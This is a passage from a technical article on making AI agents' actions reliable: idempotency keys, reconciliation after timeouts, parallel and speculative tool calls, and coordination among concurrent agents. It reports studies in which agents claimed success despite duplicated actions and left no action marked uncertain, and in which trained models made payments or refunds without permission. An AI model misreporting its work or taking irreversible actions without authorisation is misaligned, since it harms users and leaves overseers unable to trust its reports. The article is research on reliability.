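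Checking before retrying is still worthwhile because it can prevent most duplicates, even though it doesn't prevent those caused by delayed requests. Suppose, as an invented example, that of every 100 emails that time out, 50 were never sent, 40 were sent but the confirmation was lost, and 10 are still being sent. An agent that always retries causes 50 duplicates. An agent that first makes an up-to-date check finds the 40 that were sent and retries only the other 60, which causes 10 duplicates, all from delayed requests.

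### How a key prevents the duplicate

It is fairly easy to ensure that an action happens at most once, by sending the request only once, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Ensuring both is hard, according to AWS's developer guidance, *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*. An idempotency key makes it possible to do both, because the service carries out at most one request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result.

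Li's second proposition is that this is enough to make the effect happen exactly once. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service confirms it. The effect can't happen twice, because every copy of the request carries that key, including any copy still under way or duplicated by the network. It happens at least once, because the agent doesn't stop until it gets the confirmation. In the timeline, the emails would go out at 20 seconds, and the service would ignore the original request when it arrived at 90 seconds. For work that is only partly done, the proof also assumes that the service continues from where it stopped when it receives the key again.

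In Li's simulation, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. Li then changed the services so that all eleven did. With no other help, four models attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. For requests still under way it fell from 61% to 9%, and for requests delivered twice from 74% to 7%. Agents retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

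A better model can't replace the key. When a check could reveal the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation in duplicates that Li could explain. When no check could, the design of the service accounted for 81% and the model for only 8%. The choice of harness hardly mattered in either case.

A harness can do harm, though, if it retries failed requests before the model sees the error, as many software libraries do by default. With these retries, the share of episodes in which every required effect happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key. Telling the agent that each action must happen only once also helps. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases that a check could have settled.

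### Idempotency keys in practice

Real services attach conditions to their keys. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes two versions of its interface. In the older one:

- If a repeat has the same key but different details, Stripe rejects it.
- Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and then treats a repeat as a new request. An agent that resumes a stalled payment after a weekend could charge the customer again.
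- Stripe saves the first reply even if it was a server error, so retrying with the same key returns the same error.

The newer version tries to finish failed or partly finished work when a request comes in again.

Whoever creates the key has to create it once and save it. AWS warns that a key gives no protection if the program generates a new one when it restarts. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the current time period, so a harness that recalculated the key for a retry in a later period would get a different one. If the key were based on the contents alone, two separate $20 charges to the same customer would get the same key, and the service would ignore the second. A random key avoids both problems if the harness saves it with the action before sending the action.

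Letting the harness keep track of keys is also safer than leaving it to the model. Liu and colleagues asked three OpenAI models what to do after a timeout and gave them the original key. All three reused it in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in only 10 of 40 trials and retried with the wrong one in 11. The invalid key did not mislead the two stronger models. The models ran with reasoning turned off and the labels were artificial, but an agent's history can easily contain keys from other requests.

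Support for keys is patchy. Shopify requires agents to send one when they complete or cancel a purchase. The Model Context Protocol's standard labels can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov, who carried out the census of 98,291 tools mentioned earlier, note that the labels can't specify a key or a way to check what happened to a request. The protocol's tasks feature gives the agent a reference number for following a slow call. Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) moves this feature from an experimental part of the standard to an official extension. The feature doesn't help if the agent loses the reference number along with the reply.

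Keys also help little when an action involves several changes and stops partway. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 at different moments. The percentages below count only tasks that the agent could complete when nothing went wrong.

| When the fault struck | Tasks | Way of recovering | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the write | all 12 | retry without a key | 78% |
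| After the write, reply lost | all 12 | retry without a key | 21% |
| After the write, reply lost | all 12 | retry with a key, where the service accepts one | 33% |
| After the write, reply lost | all 12 | retry with a key, accepted by every service | 97% |
| Partway through the write | 4 | retry with a key | 0% |
| Partway through the write | 4 | check first, then retry | 26% |

All the recoveries in the last row came from one of the four tasks, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see which part was finished and continue from there. In a task with the version-control tool Git, the interrupted command left behind a lock file that made the retry fail. In the release task, A5 could stop after saving the record but before creating the folder. The agent would then need a read that shows the folder is missing and a tool that creates the folder without creating a second record.

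### No duplicate, but no answer

An agent can avoid duplicating an action without knowing whether the first attempt took effect. To separate the two problems, Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built a system that carries out an agent's actions, then disabled parts of it. The full system logs each action before sending it and uses keys that the receiving service honours. After a crash, it checks with the service whether the action took effect, which is called reconciliation. Xu injected ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, and the results matched.

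In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full system never repeated an effect, while three simpler systems each did so in 117. Without reconciliation, the system still never repeated an effect, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full system determined this in all 100 trials. If the outcome of A8 were left undetermined, the agent would have no duplicate file, but it could not determine whether it could go on to A9.

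This is compatible with Li's second proposition, in which a retry with a key both prevents the duplicate and brings back the answer. A key settles the outcome only if somebody repeats the request and the service returns the original result. Xu's system doesn't resend an unfinished action, but reports it as ambiguous and relies on reconciliation.

The result of 100 out of 100 follows largely from how Xu designed the system, and the trials reuse 24 cases, so it demonstrates the distinction but gives little evidence of how often the problem arises. The protection also slows execution. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows, the median time per action was 91 milliseconds longer, which is small compared with a model turn of several seconds, but the slowest actions took over a second longer. When Xu made the system's record-keeping fail,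 it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark actions as finished without a record.

The harness has to log an action before starting it, because a crash would otherwise leave no record of the attempt. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) does this. After a crash, it either gives the model a placeholder result reading "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or stops until a person resolves the uncertainty.

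A log shows only that the action may have happened. In tests described in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several machines, the agent crashed six times just after an outside service had saved a change. The system was configured to treat the action as safe to repeat, but the service ignored the keys meant to identify repeated requests, so the retries created six duplicates. Every run still ended with the correct final output, so a test of the output alone would have missed the duplicates.

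The agent's own report doesn't reliably reveal duplicates either. Of the 1,279 episodes in Li's main experiment that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Finding out whether customers got two emails therefore requires checking the email service's records.

### Waiting, retrying, undoing or asking a person

If the first attempt carried a key that the service honours and has not yet deleted, the agent should retry with that key. It doesn't need to check first whether that attempt succeeded.

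Without a key, the agent should check whether the action took effect, and wait before trusting an answer that it did not. How well this works depends on how long requests can be delayed. Li compared several waiting times for a fixed delay of 90 seconds and for delays ranging from 40 seconds to two hours. Success meant that the agent finished the task and no required effect happened more than once.

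| Policy | Success, fixed delay | Success, varying delay | Average time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the harness adding missing ones | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

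Waiting did slightly better than using keys when the delay was short and the wait was longer than the delay. When delays were long and unpredictable, even waiting an hour did worse than using a key. The exact percentages for varying delays depend on the range Li chose.

While it waits, the agent can take actions that don't depend on the missing result. If A6 times out, it can go ahead with A7 and A8, but not with A9. Similarly, in one of Li's episodes, GPT-6 Astra's LinkedIn post timed out, and it published the announcement on another platform before going back to check.

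Undoing an action makes sense only once the agent knows that the action happened. Deleting a surplus folder is then harmless. Refunding a second charge is less satisfactory because the customer was still charged twice for a while, so Li counts the charge as a duplicate even if it is refunded. People outside the system may also have reacted already, as when a supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it (Trofimov and Novikov's example). Undoing is harder still if other agents have built on the result.

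The agent should ask a person about any remaining writes that have no key, can't be reliably checked and can't be undone. Li's results support this. Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes that they had no means of checking, compared with 28% of those they could check in an up-to-date list and 31% of those where the list lagged. They asked the simulated operator in 87% of the cases they couldn't check, but when they had a list, they trusted it even though it didn't yet show the delayed request. The simulated operator always knew the truth and normally answered within 15 minutes, which most companies can't match.

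The harness should therefore not promise checks that it may be unable to carry out. In one of Li's tests, the harness sent the model a message that it would verify the outcome before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator about delayed requests in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness couldn't see delayed requests either. A message that the outcome was unknown would have avoided this false reassurance.

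If nobody can find out in time, the decision depends on which mistake costs more. Let *q* be the chance that the action has not happened and never will, *M* the cost of leaving it undone, and *D* the cost of doing it twice. Retrying is the better choice if

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

In the earlier example, 50 of the 60 emails that the agent could not find had never been sent, so *q* is 0.83. If a missing announcement costs the company $2,000 and a repeated one costs $500, the expected cost per email is about $1,667 for not resending and $83 for resending, so the agent should resend the emails. Suppose a bank transfer with the same *q* costs $50 if it is a day late and $10,000 if it goes out twice. The expected cost is then about $42 for waiting and $1,667 for repeating the transfer, so the agent should wait until someone has checked with the bank.

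## Running several calls at once within one agent

An agent that waits for each result has at most one action whose outcome is unknown. Sending several calls before checking any results can leave several outcomes unknown at once and gives the agent fewer chances to change course. How many chances it loses depends on how it combines the calls.

| Form | How it works | What the agent can't see or correct midway |
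|---|---|---|
| Several calls in one turn | the model requests a set of calls and gets all the results together | it can't use one result to change or cancel another call in the set |
| Tool program | the model writes a short program in which later calls use earlier results | it can't reconsider a later call unless the program contains a condition for that |
| Speculative call | the harness guesses the next call and starts it while the model is still reasoning | it loses no results, but it can't prevent a call that it never requested |

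### Several calls in one turn

When a model requests several calls in one turn, it reasons once for the whole set, and all the results enter the history together.

According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, calls in the same turn have no order, so the developer's software may run them at the same time or one after another. Claude should therefore put dependent calls in separate turns, but it occasionally puts them in the same turn, for example when it creates something and updates it. Anthropic advises developers to run the whole set and return the error from any call that failed because something was missing. Claude then repeats that call. Anthropic warns against switching to sequential execution, which "adds latency and masks the issue".

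This advice works for reads and for writes that fail visibly. It is riskier for writes that can fail silently, such as copying into a folder that doesn't exist yet, because the call may not return an error. It also comes too late if the set included an irreversible action. A harness that runs writes should test each set for conflicts, as described earlier, and run every irreversible action alone.

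### Settings that limit the model to one call per turn

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow several calls per turn by default and let developers turn this off:

- In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the setting is `parallel_tool_calls`. If it is `false`, the model makes either no call or one call per turn.
- For Claude, the setting is `disable_parallel_tool_use`. Anthropic specifies that it belongs inside the `tool_choice` part of the request. If it is `true`, Claude makes at most one call when `tool_choice` is `auto`, and exactly one when it is `any` or `tool`.

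Developers can also tell the model how many calls to make. In *W&D*, a study of research agents, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) did this with a message before every turn, and the models followed it closely. A model can still ignore an instruction, so a harness that must never run two writes at once should also queue them.

These settings limit how many calls the model requests, but one call can still run a script that makes twenty changes. The settings also don't make the agent check anything. Gemini CLI, for example, ran `mkdir` and `move` as separate commands and still missed the failure.

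### Parallel searches

Reads are the safest calls to run together because they can't conflict with one another. Lin and colleagues tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent could search, and it could read pages through a second model that extracted the information the agent asked for. The table shows results for GPT-5 on 100 questions, with a limit of either 10 or 100 turns. All the models in the study are from 2025.

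| Calls per turn | Correct, limit of 10 turns | Correct, limit of 100 turns | Average turns used, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 66% | 45.7 |
| 2 | 45% | 68% | 27.1 |
| 3 | 48% | 68% | 23.8 |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 56% | 63% | 15.2 |

When the agent made three calls per turn instead of one, the cost of the 100 questions fell from $102.50 to $65.70, and the average time per question fell from 1,523 to 904 seconds. The agent made around 70 calls per question instead of 45, but it reasoned only about half as often.

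With 100 questions, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, so the scores in the 100-turn column don't differ reliably. The savings are much clearer than any effect on accuracy. Extra calls helped more under the 10-turn limit, where an agent making one call per turn could gather very little information before answering.

Parallel reads can also expose a silent failure. In one run, the page reader could not extract text from a PDF about tuition fees at Virginia Tech, and the second model invented an answer. The agent that made one call at a time accepted it. The parallel agent had asked for the same information in several ways, received answers that disagreed, and searched again. Comparing answers exposes the failure only if the faulty calls give different wrong answers. Lin and colleagues picked this example and don't report how often this happens.

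They also varied the number of calls during a run. A schedule that started with three calls per turn and later dropped to two and then one scored 74%, compared with 68% for three calls throughout and 63% for a schedule that rose from one to three. Lin and colleagues conclude that an agent should explore widely first and narrow its search later. However, the first drop came only after turn 25, and runs on that schedule averaged 23.5 turns. Many runs must have ended before the schedule differed from three calls throughout, so much of the six-point gap is probably due to chance. When GPT-5 chose the number itself, it scored 72%.

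Making three calls per turn did not reduce the number of turns for every model. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 52.5 turns instead of 78 and scored about the same, but Qwen3-235B needed 52.1 instead of 18.5, and its score rose only from 8% to 11%.

### Parallel writes

The best direct comparison on writes comes from Meta's *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on a simulated phone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. The agents normally made one call per turn, and the researchers ran a separate comparison to see whether this limited them. One set of 160 tasks, called Execution, requires many writes. In one task, the agent has to add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger. All the models in the comparison are from 2025.

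| Model | Success, one call per turn | Success, parallel calls | Change in time | Change in turns | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 7.5% | +71 s | −1.0 | +1,786 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 59.7% | −68 s | −10.7 | −345 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 34.9% | −64 s | −14.0 | −160 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 51.7% | −435 s | −13.0 | −5,109 |

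Differences of one to three points could easily be chance with this many tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's drop of 6.3 points is less likely to be chance, but making calls before seeing earlier results may not be the cause. The model saved only one turn on average, so it can hardly have grouped many calls, yet it took longer and wrote more. It may have struggled with the parallel format.

In a second set of tasks, the agent had to act at the right moment, for example by ordering a cab if nobody replied within three minutes. Every configuration succeeded less than 10% of the time in either mode, and success rates changed by only −1.3 to +1.5 points between modes. Parallel calls saved time in three of the four configurations but increased output tokens in three.

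The comparison provides little evidence about the value of checking each step. Gaia2 compares the agent's writes with a reference list and fails any run that contains a wrong write, so an agent that works one call at a time gets no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. The researchers also have tasks in which tools fail at random, but they left them out of this comparison. Their results suggest that capable models lose little by grouping writes when the tools work, but don't show what happens when a write fails silently.

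### Calls that start before the model asks

Even an agent that makes one call at a time can save some waiting if the harness guesses the next call. Bai and colleagues found that tools accounted for 16 to 37% of the total time in their tests. If *f* is that share, perfect guessing could make the agent at most 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times. Their system, SPORK, works as follows:

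1. The model starts reasoning about its next action.
2. After the first token, the harness starts a second copy of the same generation and makes it write a tool call immediately.
3. If the copy is confident about which tool to use, the harness runs the call while the original continues reasoning. Otherwise, the harness can try again later, when there is more reasoning for the copy to use.
4. When the original requests a call, the harness compares the two. If the tool and all the arguments match, the agent gets the early result. If not, the harness discards that result and runs the requested call.

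The harness measures confidence as the lowest probability the copy assigned to any token in the tool's name, and requires it to be at least 0.90. The name is usually easy to guess, but the arguments are not. On GAIA, Qwen3-32B (2025) guessed the exact arguments in 7.6% of cases at the start of its reasoning, 61% four-fifths of the way through, and 97.5% at the end. An earlier guess can hide more of the waiting time but is less likely to be right.

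On 165 GAIA questions, SPORK reduced the median time from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds and the 95th-percentile time from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point. Guessing saves time only if the share of turns with an accepted guess, multiplied by the time each accepted guess saves, exceeds the overhead per turn. With an overhead of 0.35 seconds and an accepted guess on 37% of turns, each accepted guess has to save more than 0.95 seconds. This explains why the gain was much smaller on HotPotQA, where a tool call took only 0.9 seconds.

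The model still sees each result before choosing its next action, so speculation still allows a check after each step. The risk is that the harness runs calls the model never requested. A wrongly guessed search wastes only a little money and capacity, but running A10 by mistake could email every customer. SPORK therefore speculates only on tools marked read-only and waits for the model to request a write before running it. This protection fails if a tool that writes is mislabeled as read-only.

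### Programs that use earlier results

A model can save more turns by writing several dependent calls at once. LLMCompiler, from 2024, was an early system of this kind. As Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, the model writes a dependency graph and a separate program runs the calls, with independent ones in parallel. CodeAct, from the same year, instead lets the model write Python, which can also contain loops, calculations and conditions.

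The tool programs in Kovalenko and Redchych's own test environment, EffectWorld, are more limited. A later call can only pick out part of an earlier result, such as the first event in a list. This makes it easy for the harness to work out the dependencies before it runs anything. Python is harder to analyse in advance, but it can include checks. A program for A5 to A8 might look like this:

```
release = create_release(version, files, notes, customers)
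if not folder_exists(release.folder):
    stop("The release record exists but the folder is missing")
for file in files:
    copy(file, release.folder)
```

The second line tests for the missing folder without using a model turn. In the earlier example, a release covering A1 to A8 in one turn took 19 seconds without checks, not counting the user's confirmation time. With every write checked, it took 27 seconds, compared with 33 by levels.

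The program can test only for problems the model thought of when writing it. If the folder exists but contains last month's files, this program will copy the new ones beside them. An agent that listed the folder and read the result might have noticed the old files. If the program stops partway, the changes it has already made remain, so it should report which calls finished.

Kovalenko and Redchych trained several versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, to work both with programs and one call at a time. The versions used different training data, and the table gives success rates for two of them.

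| Tasks | Version 1, programs | Version 1, single calls | Version 2, programs | Version 2, single calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 498 office tasks of familiar kinds | 99.4% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 775 office tasks, some of new kinds | 81.2% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| 547 shopping tasks with unseen tools | 79.0% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 85.2% |

On the familiar tasks, version 1 needed 41% fewer turns with tool calls when it wrote programs. The model ran only 25% fewer times in total, probably because it still had to write its final answers and ask for confirmation. In the shopping results, programs did slightly better than single calls in one version and slightly worse in the other.

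The training caused a more serious problem on the shopping tasks. When using programs, the original model paid, cancelled or requested a refund without permission 7 times, compared with 37 times for version 1 and 24 for version 2. Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had learned to ask before using particular tools, not before irreversible actions in general. This compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show that programs caused the problem. The result is still a reason to have the harness enforce confirmation, because a program gives the user fewer opportunities to object.

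### Calls written as code

Larger models can write tool programs without special training. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a later version of the tool-calling benchmark mentioned earlier. Each model did the tasks once with calls in the usual JSON format and once by writing a Python script. The models date from November 2024 to July 2026 and include GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025.

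Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each gained 10.6 points. But the average across all 14 was slightly lower with scripts (77.0% versus 78.6%) because the other three lost 20 to 27 points. Those three often wrote the characters `\n` instead of a line break, so their longer scripts did not run. Patel and colleagues see this as a weakness of older generations. However, one of the three, GPT-5.4-mini, is newer than GPT-5, which did better with scripts, so developers have to test the particular model they use.

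On the benchmark's main tasks with several independent calls, scripts scored 71.4% on average and ordinary calls 85.5%, a gap largely due to the same three models. Scripts had an advantage when a task needed a very high number of calls. With ordinary calls, Claude Sonnet 5 made every required call when a task needed up to 70, but it succeeded in 75% of tasks at 72 calls and in none at 100. With a script, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 ordinary calls, so this limit doesn't apply to every model. Scripts also used fewer tokens once a task needed more than about 26 calls, because a loop is shorter than a long list of calls.

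In a separate test with chains of 2 to 20 dependent calls, scripts were faster for 13 of the 14 models and typically took about half as long. With scripts, accuracy improved for six models, fell for seven and stayed the same for one. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. The test had only 52 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough.

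The tools in this study only returned the inputs they received. In one task, the model had to get the circumference of a circle from one tool and pass it to another. The first tool returned only the radius, so the script calculated the circumference itself. The study therefore measures whether models can write the right calls in the right format, not whether an agent can safely continue without seeing what a read found or what a write changed.

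### When an extra turn does more harm than good

The strongest evidence against working one call at a time comes from a study of telephone networks. Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Machines*, had agents assign an internet address to a phone. The correct procedure took three calls, to authorise the phone, look up the address reserved for it and record the assignment. The researchers compared four arrangements:

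| Where the procedure was | Who ran the steps | Approximate model turns |
|---|---|---|
| in the agent's standing instructions | the agent, one call at a time | 4 |
| in a database that the agent had to consult | the agent, one call at a time | 5 |
| in the user's request | the agent, one call at a time | 4 |
| inside a single tool | fixed code, after one call from the agent | 2 |

Each arrangement ran 200 times, 50 times with each of four open Qwen models. The single tool was the fastest and produced correct runs most often.

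Most of the errors came from the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters. It repeated calls, stopped early or used tools unrelated to the procedure. The three larger models were highly reliable on this short procedure, so the single tool had much less to improve. The study compared an agent with code that people had written in advance, so it doesn't show that a program written by the agent would do as well. The few errors with the single tool were mostly repeated calls to it, so a tool like this needs an idempotency key if a repeat could do harm.

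The agents became less reliable as the number of calls they had to make one at a time rose from 5 to 50. The models with 9 and 35 billion parameters were already much less reliable at 20 calls. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is trained for tool use, was nearly perfect up to 30 but had declined substantially by 50. Most failed runs stopped before the end. Each call only read one measurement of a region's network and none needed another's result, so the agent had no useful chance to change course between calls, and each extra turn was another chance to stop too soon. Garigipati and colleagues did not try the single tool at these lengths, but a loop could have made all 50 calls without the model having to keep track of them.

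Every turn is a chance to make a mistake because the model has to find its place in a growing history, choose the next call and copy the right values into it. In the MD5 experiment described earlier, for example, the model passed four numbers on in the wrong order. Let *e* be the chance that an extra turn introduces an error, and *s* the chance that the previous call failed silently. With *d* and *r* again standing for the chances of detecting and repairing that failure, an extra turn spent looking at the result reduces errors if

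*s* × *d* × *r* > *e*

With *d* = 0.9, *r* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.005, looking at the previous call's result in a separate turn prevents more errors than it causes only if that call fails silently more than about 0.6% of the time. If A5 fails silently 2% of the time, looking prevents about 17 errors in 1,000 releases and causes 5. If a copy fails silently 0.1% of the time, looking prevents fewer than one error in 1,000 and still causes 5. The rule gives all errors equal weight, so an extra look before an irreversible action can be worthwhile even when the failure rate is below the threshold.

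The harness can often check the result in code, which avoids *e*. OpenAI advises developers to combine functions that are always called in sequence. In the release task, the company could combine A5 to A8 into one tool that creates the folder, checks it, copies the files and compares them with the originals. The agent would still make A9 and A10 as separate calls, after seeing that the tool had succeeded.

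A combined tool is less flexible, because its code can't respond to situations its author didn't foresee. A timeout is also harder to interpret, because the tool may have stopped after any of its actions. The tool should therefore save its progress after each action and continue from there when the agent calls it again with the same key.

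## Running several agents at once on shared data

A single agent keeps all its results in one history, whether it makes its calls one at a time or in parallel. When several agents work at the same time, each has its own history. If one agent changes data that another has already read, the second agent's history is out of date, and nothing in it shows the change. Database engineers call this a stale read, and it can make a run go wrong even when no agent makes a mistake.

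### Two correct agents and a wrong result

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records such a run on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of machines. Each program has a deployment, an entry that specifies which image (packaged version of the program) to run. A faulty update had put the wrong image on three deployments, named geo, profile and reservation.

Agent A had to find and repair every deployment with a wrong image. Agent B had to prepare a canary of geo, a trial release that would later receive a small share of real traffic. B had to read which image geo was using and create a new deployment, geo-canary, with the same image.

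| Time | Action | What has gone out of date |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 s | A lists the deployments and finds three to repair | nothing |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image, which is still the wrong one | nothing |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with that image | A's list, which lacks geo-canary |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three deployments | B's record of geo's image |

Both agents reported success, but geo-canary still had the wrong image. No alarm went off because geo-canary was not yet running. The fault would have appeared only when real traffic reached it.

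Checking each step would not have helped B. If B had compared geo-canary with geo at 6.1 seconds, it would have found matching images, but they stopped matching two seconds later. A's final check returned a list that included geo-canary, but A judged the new deployment to be outside its task. A fixed script that tested every deployment's image after both agents had finished would have caught the fault.

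### What serializable means

A parallel run is serializable if its result equals that of some order in which the agents run one at a time. Two agents have two possible orders:

- If A runs first, it repairs geo, and B then copies the correct image.
- If B runs first, it copies the wrong image, and A then finds four wrong deployments and repairs them all.

Geo-canary ends up with the correct image either way, so the recorded run matches neither order and is not serializable.

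The cause is a pair of write-after-read conflicts that no single order of the agents can satisfy. A listed the deployments before B added one, so A would have to run first. B read geo's image before A changed it, so B would have to run first. More generally, if we draw an arrow for each conflict from the agent that acted first to the other agent and the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable.

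A serializable result isn't always the one people want. Suppose a second agent removes an unsubscribed customer just after A4 in the release task has read the customer list. A10 still emails that customer. The run is serializable because the result is the same as if the whole release had come before the removal. If the company wants removals to come first, it has to specify that order.

### Why separate write areas are not enough

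Lyu and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tells parallel agents to work on separate sets of files, which stops them from overwriting each other's work. A and B already followed such a rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one, but a problem still arose from what they read.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a similar case in which four agents work on one software bug. Two of them read a shared description that names PostgreSQL as the database. A third then changes the description to SQLite. The first two write an update script and tests for the wrong database, each in its own area, and no error appears.

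Assigning agents separate areas of the shared data is safe only if no agent reads what another may change. That is hard to guarantee in advance, because agents often search a whole project or list a whole cluster before deciding what to do.

### Separate copies, locks and retries

Running one agent at a time prevents stale reads between agents if each starts from the current data, but it is slower than running them in parallel. Three older remedies are meant to prevent stale reads while keeping some of the speed of parallel work.

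The first gives each agent its own copy of the data and merges the copies later. On its own, this would not have protected the canary. A's copy would contain three repairs, B's would contain a new deployment with the wrong image, and the merge would combine them without finding any overlap. Code has the same problem. In an example from *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent renames a function while another writes code in a different file that uses the old name. The files merge cleanly, but the program breaks.

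Tests after the merge can catch that kind of fault, so separate copies are a good choice for software. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system called CAID that scored 63.3% with separate copies and checks at the merge, against 55.5% with a shared workspace and 57.2% with a single agent. But agents can't make private copies of a live cluster or a payment service and merge them back afterwards.

The second remedy is locks. An agent locks whatever it reads or writes and holds the locks until it finishes. Other agents can still read what it has read, but they can't change it. The third is abort and retry. The agents work without locks, and the system checks at the end whether anything they read has changed. If so, it discards the affected agent's work and restarts that agent.

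Databases use both methods successfully because their operations usually take milliseconds. An agent may reason for minutes between a read and a write, so other agents wait longer for its locks, and a retry throws away more work. Lyu and colleagues reran the canary case under each method, and the agents moved more slowly than in the trace above.

| Method | Total time | Canary's image | What happened |
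|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | correct | – |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | wrong | the same stale reads as before |
| Locks | 53.1 s | correct | the agents blocked each other, and B had to start again |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | correct | B lost about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | correct | B corrected one setting |

With locks, B could not add a deployment because A had listed them all, and A could not repair geo's image because B had read it. After about 16 seconds, each was waiting for the other, a deadlock. The system cancelled B's work, let A finish and then restarted B.

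Under abort and retry, each of A's repairs counted as a change to something B had read, because B had looked over the whole cluster at the start. The system could not tell B which part of its work was affected, so B redid all of it.

Khan's system, S-Bus, applies abort and retry to shared documents. It logs what each agent reads and rejects a write if any of those documents has changed since the agent read it. In the database example, it would reject the update script, and the agent would read the new description and rewrite the script. S-Bus keeps its log for the whole session because agents also rely on things they read much earlier. In Khan's main test, a log of a single step's reads covered only 26% of the documents that step referred to.

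Preserving every agent's writes can make contradictions more common. When several agents edited the same text, a judge model found contradictions in all the results that S-Bus had protected, compared with 86% of those where later versions overwrote earlier ones, because overwriting removed some of the contradictory text.

### CoAgent's notices and undo

CoAgent lets all agents keep working and repairs the conflicts as they arise. It sits between the agents and their tools:

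1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order, for example A before B. The final result has to match that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool that writes also comes with a way to undo the change, such as saving a database before deleting it.
3. Writes take effect at once. If A changes something that B has read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to B's history. B judges whether the change matters and corrects only what depended on the old value.
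4. If B has already changed something that A reads later, CoAgent gives A the value from before B's change. If two writes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's write and applies both in the right order.
5. An action that nobody can undo, such as an email or a payment, waits until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

In the canary case, B received its notice at 15.7 seconds, when A repaired geo. B then reread geo and changed the canary's image with one call, which cleared the fault 6.4 seconds after A's write. A had nothing to correct because it came first in the order and should have seen a list without geo-canary.

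Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because two-way notices could create an endless loop. For example, if one agent has to set *x* to half of *y* and another has to set *y* to half of *x*, each change would trigger a notice that makes the other agent recalculate.

### Ten workloads built to conflict

Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, running each pair ten times under each method. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

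| Method | Speed compared with one at a time | Tokens compared with one at a time | Interruptions per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about the same | none |
| Locks | 1.04× | higher | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | none |

Uncoordinated agents passed 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the pass rate of running one agent at a time. The shortfall came from five of 100 trials, in which an agent received a notice and wrongly decided it didn't matter. With so few trials, the true rate of such misjudgements could be between about 2% and 11%.

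The researchers took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks, where tasks do not interfere with one another, and wrote a second task by hand to conflict with each. Because the workloads were chosen to conflict, the 13% figure does not measure how often parallel agents fail in ordinary use.

The chosen workloads also show locks and retries at their slowest, because both add much less delay when conflicts are rare. If only one pair of tasks in ten conflicted and the other nine ran at the uncoordinated speed, abort and retry would take about 71% as long as running one agent at a time, and CoAgent about 67%. A team whose agents rarely touch the same data would therefore gain little speed by switching from retries to CoAgent, though retries still require a system that can hold back writes until the final check.

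CoAgent's guarantee of a serializable result rests on three assumptions:

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone, whichever order the agents ran in.
- Every action on shared data goes through a tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, and the agent reads each notice before it acts again.
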